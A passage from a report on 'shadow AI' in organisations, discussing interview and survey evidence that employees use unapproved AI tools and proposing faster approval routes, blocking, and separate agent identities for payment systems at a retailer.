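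Faster approval may not solve the problem. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 32 people at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations, who said that unapproved use began before the organisations provided official tools and continued afterwards. Gartner (2026) reports that 88% of employees with access to their company's AI tools also use personal ones for work, often to save time. Approval delays may push some people towards unapproved tools, but many of these employees already had an approved tool and preferred another.

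These findings are also mostly about chatbots and other tools that people operate themselves. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found no unapproved use of agents at the organisations they studied. An employee can paste a complaint into a personal chatbot without help, but the chatbot can't pay a refund unless somebody gives it access to the payment system. The most likely way around the rules at the retailer is for an employee to let an agent use their login, which is another reason for the payment software to require the agent's own identity.

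Blocking works better if the official route is quick. The retailer could let users make small grants immediately and promise a decision from the resource owner within two working days. Serious requests could take up to ten working days, with a small trial in the meantime where it is safe. If a deadline passes without a decision, the request should go to a named substitute. The only organisation in the Australian interviews that reported no unapproved use credited its early and thorough blocking of AI tools. One case can't show that blocking was the reason, and an organisation that blocks AI on its own computers may not notice employees using it on their phones.
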